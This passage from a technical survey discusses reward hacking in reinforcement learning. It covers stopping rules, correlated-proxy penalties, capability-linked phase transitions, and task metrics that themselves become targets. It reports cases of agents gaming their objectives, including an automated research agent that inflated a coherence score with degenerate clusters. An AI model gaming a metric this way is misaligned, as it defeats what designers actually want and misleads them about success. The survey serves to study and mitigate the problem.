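Here ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behavior. In the two-dimensional case, the angle is about 63 degrees and the right side is 2.0. The left side is 2.24 until the policy runs out of spare time and 0.71 afterward, so training stops at x = 0.37. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

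Stopping there avoids the decline but also gives up most of the available reward, since x could have been 1. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar loss in their experiments. They generated 30,400 data points from small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly drawn reward functions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

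The rule requires a limit on the angle, which a designer rarely knows, and if the limit is too low, the protection can fail completely. The experiments also used an algorithm with full knowledge of each environment, so they avoided the exploration problems that make DoorKey difficult. A DoorKey policy that settles into circling before reaching the goal has no early improvement to preserve, so stopping early would only leave it untrained.

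### Proxies that work for ordinary behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the requirement of identical rankings with a weaker one. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

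This is less strict than unhackability, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling. Their description leaves out potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies even though the shaped reward is not a scaled copy of the true reward.

Whether a failure counts as reward hacking can depend on the choice of base policy. Judged by success rate, the circling DoorKey policy is clearly reward hacking if the base policy can solve the puzzle, but not if the base policy was trained without shaping, because that policy succeeded even less often. If the base policy never reaches the goal, the correlation is undefined because the true reward is always 0.

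Their main theorem limits how far the true return can fall. Let r be the correlation, and let Δ and Δ̃ be the changes in true and proxy return relative to the base policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

Δ ≥ (1/r) · [Δ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The χ² term measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the states and actions it visits, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. Subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy return therefore limits exploitation. The bound holds only if the new policy never goes where the base policy has zero probability of going.

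In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. The base policy's true reward was −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while training with the penalty added raised it to −1,150. These are medians over five seeds, using the best penalty strength tested. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble identifying that strength.

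The student project described earlier penalized differences in the choice of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail over long episodes, where small differences in action add up to very different states. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy scored −72,600, and policies trained with the two action-based penalties scored slightly worse, at −73,400 and −74,800. The policy trained with a penalty on differences in visits to states and actions scored −47,600.

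### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of how reward hacking changes with an agent's capability. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments and trained policy networks of different sizes on them. With five of the proxies, the true return fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly at a certain level of capability, a change they call a phase transition.

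One of the four comes from a traffic simulation in which cars merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge a car without disturbing the other cars much, but larger ones kept it waiting on the ramp. This raised the average speed on the highway but left the car's passengers stuck.

Larger networks didn't always do worse. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded an agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. More capable agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored higher. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level.

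Later work gives more support to the general finding that training on a proxy can lead to poor true returns than to the claim that the change is abrupt. Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the four environments and found that training on the proxy alone again led to very poor true returns, but they compared penalties, not network sizes, so their results don't test the transitions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) had already argued that extremal failures are hard to foresee because they involve a sharp change as a system scales up. Karwowski and colleagues give a small example in which the best policy jumps from one corner of the space to another once the angle between the rewards passes a threshold. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of anecdotes that large pretrained models haven't solved the problem and can make it worse.

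When a language model writes the reward function, "capability" can refer to the language model or to the policy that learns from the reward. Pan and colleagues varied the policy, while Wang and colleagues compared language models. A more capable language model may leave fewer faults in the reward code, but a more capable policy is more likely to find those that remain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

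Goodhart's law concerns a measure that people had some reason to trust. Nobody judges success in DoorKey by counting forward moves. Designers add shaping terms to help the agent learn, and a term can do that even if it is useless as a measure of success. For example, the discounted total from potential-based shaping is the same for every episode with the same starting state, so it contains no information about success, but the shaping can still speed up learning. The goal reward tracks success closely but gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. The law applies better to the shaped reward as a whole than to a single shaping term, because training maximizes the whole reward.

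More optimization makes a Goodhart effect worse, so a failure that shrinks with more optimization is of another kind. On KeyCorridor, longer training on first-attempt reward functions raised average success, so part of the original shortfall was probably due to too little training. Circling for a bonus too small to outweigh the goal reward is also a learning failure, since a better learner would finish the task.

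Coding errors don't fit Goodhart's law well either. A shaping term that looks up a nonexistent field gives the agent no proxy to exploit. If the language model misreads action 0 and writes code that rewards left turns, the agent has something to exploit, but left turns never had a useful relationship with success that could collapse. The confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe is closer to the law, since reaching the instrumental goal is a sign that the terminal goal is near.

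### The task metric as a second proxy

Eureka and similar systems protect against faulty shaping terms by using a task metric to select reward functions. The metric then becomes a target, and the search can exploit whatever the metric leaves out. For example, Eureka's humanoid threw a package it was supposed to push.

People who design rewards by hand face the same risk. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving cars. Researchers explained how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. According to the paper, there was no known research on the consequences of this practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues later published *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle names two of these consequences, overfitting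 and invalid task specifications. A reward overfits when repeated adjustment makes it suit the test conditions but not the task in general.

Part of this is regressional Goodhart. Suppose a search tests 16 reward functions that are all equally good, and luck in training gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the luck is normally distributed, the best score will be about 18 points too high on average. With 80 functions, it will be about 24 points too high. Training a new policy on the winning function with a fresh seed gives an estimate without this bias. Wang and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their best-of-three comparison, because the success rates they report come from a new policy rather than the probe runs used for selection.

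A fresh seed doesn't help if the metric is incomplete. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an automated research agent that had to build a hierarchy of clusters and maximize a coherence score. The agent raised the score by creating more and finer clusters, but this left only one item in each cluster at the deepest levels. The developers limited the number of levels and added another measure of usability. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, which the paper attributes to a real conflict between them.

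Selection can also favor rewards that work only in the environment where the program tests them. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the reward may lead to bad behavior in new ones. They propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and act cautiously where that evidence is weak. For generated rewards, a simpler precaution is to test the selected function on layouts or tasks that were not used in the search.

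Asking people to judge the reward adds another measure that can be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward function's ranking of behavior agrees with a person's preferences. According to the paper, the score may be unreliable and mislead the designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.
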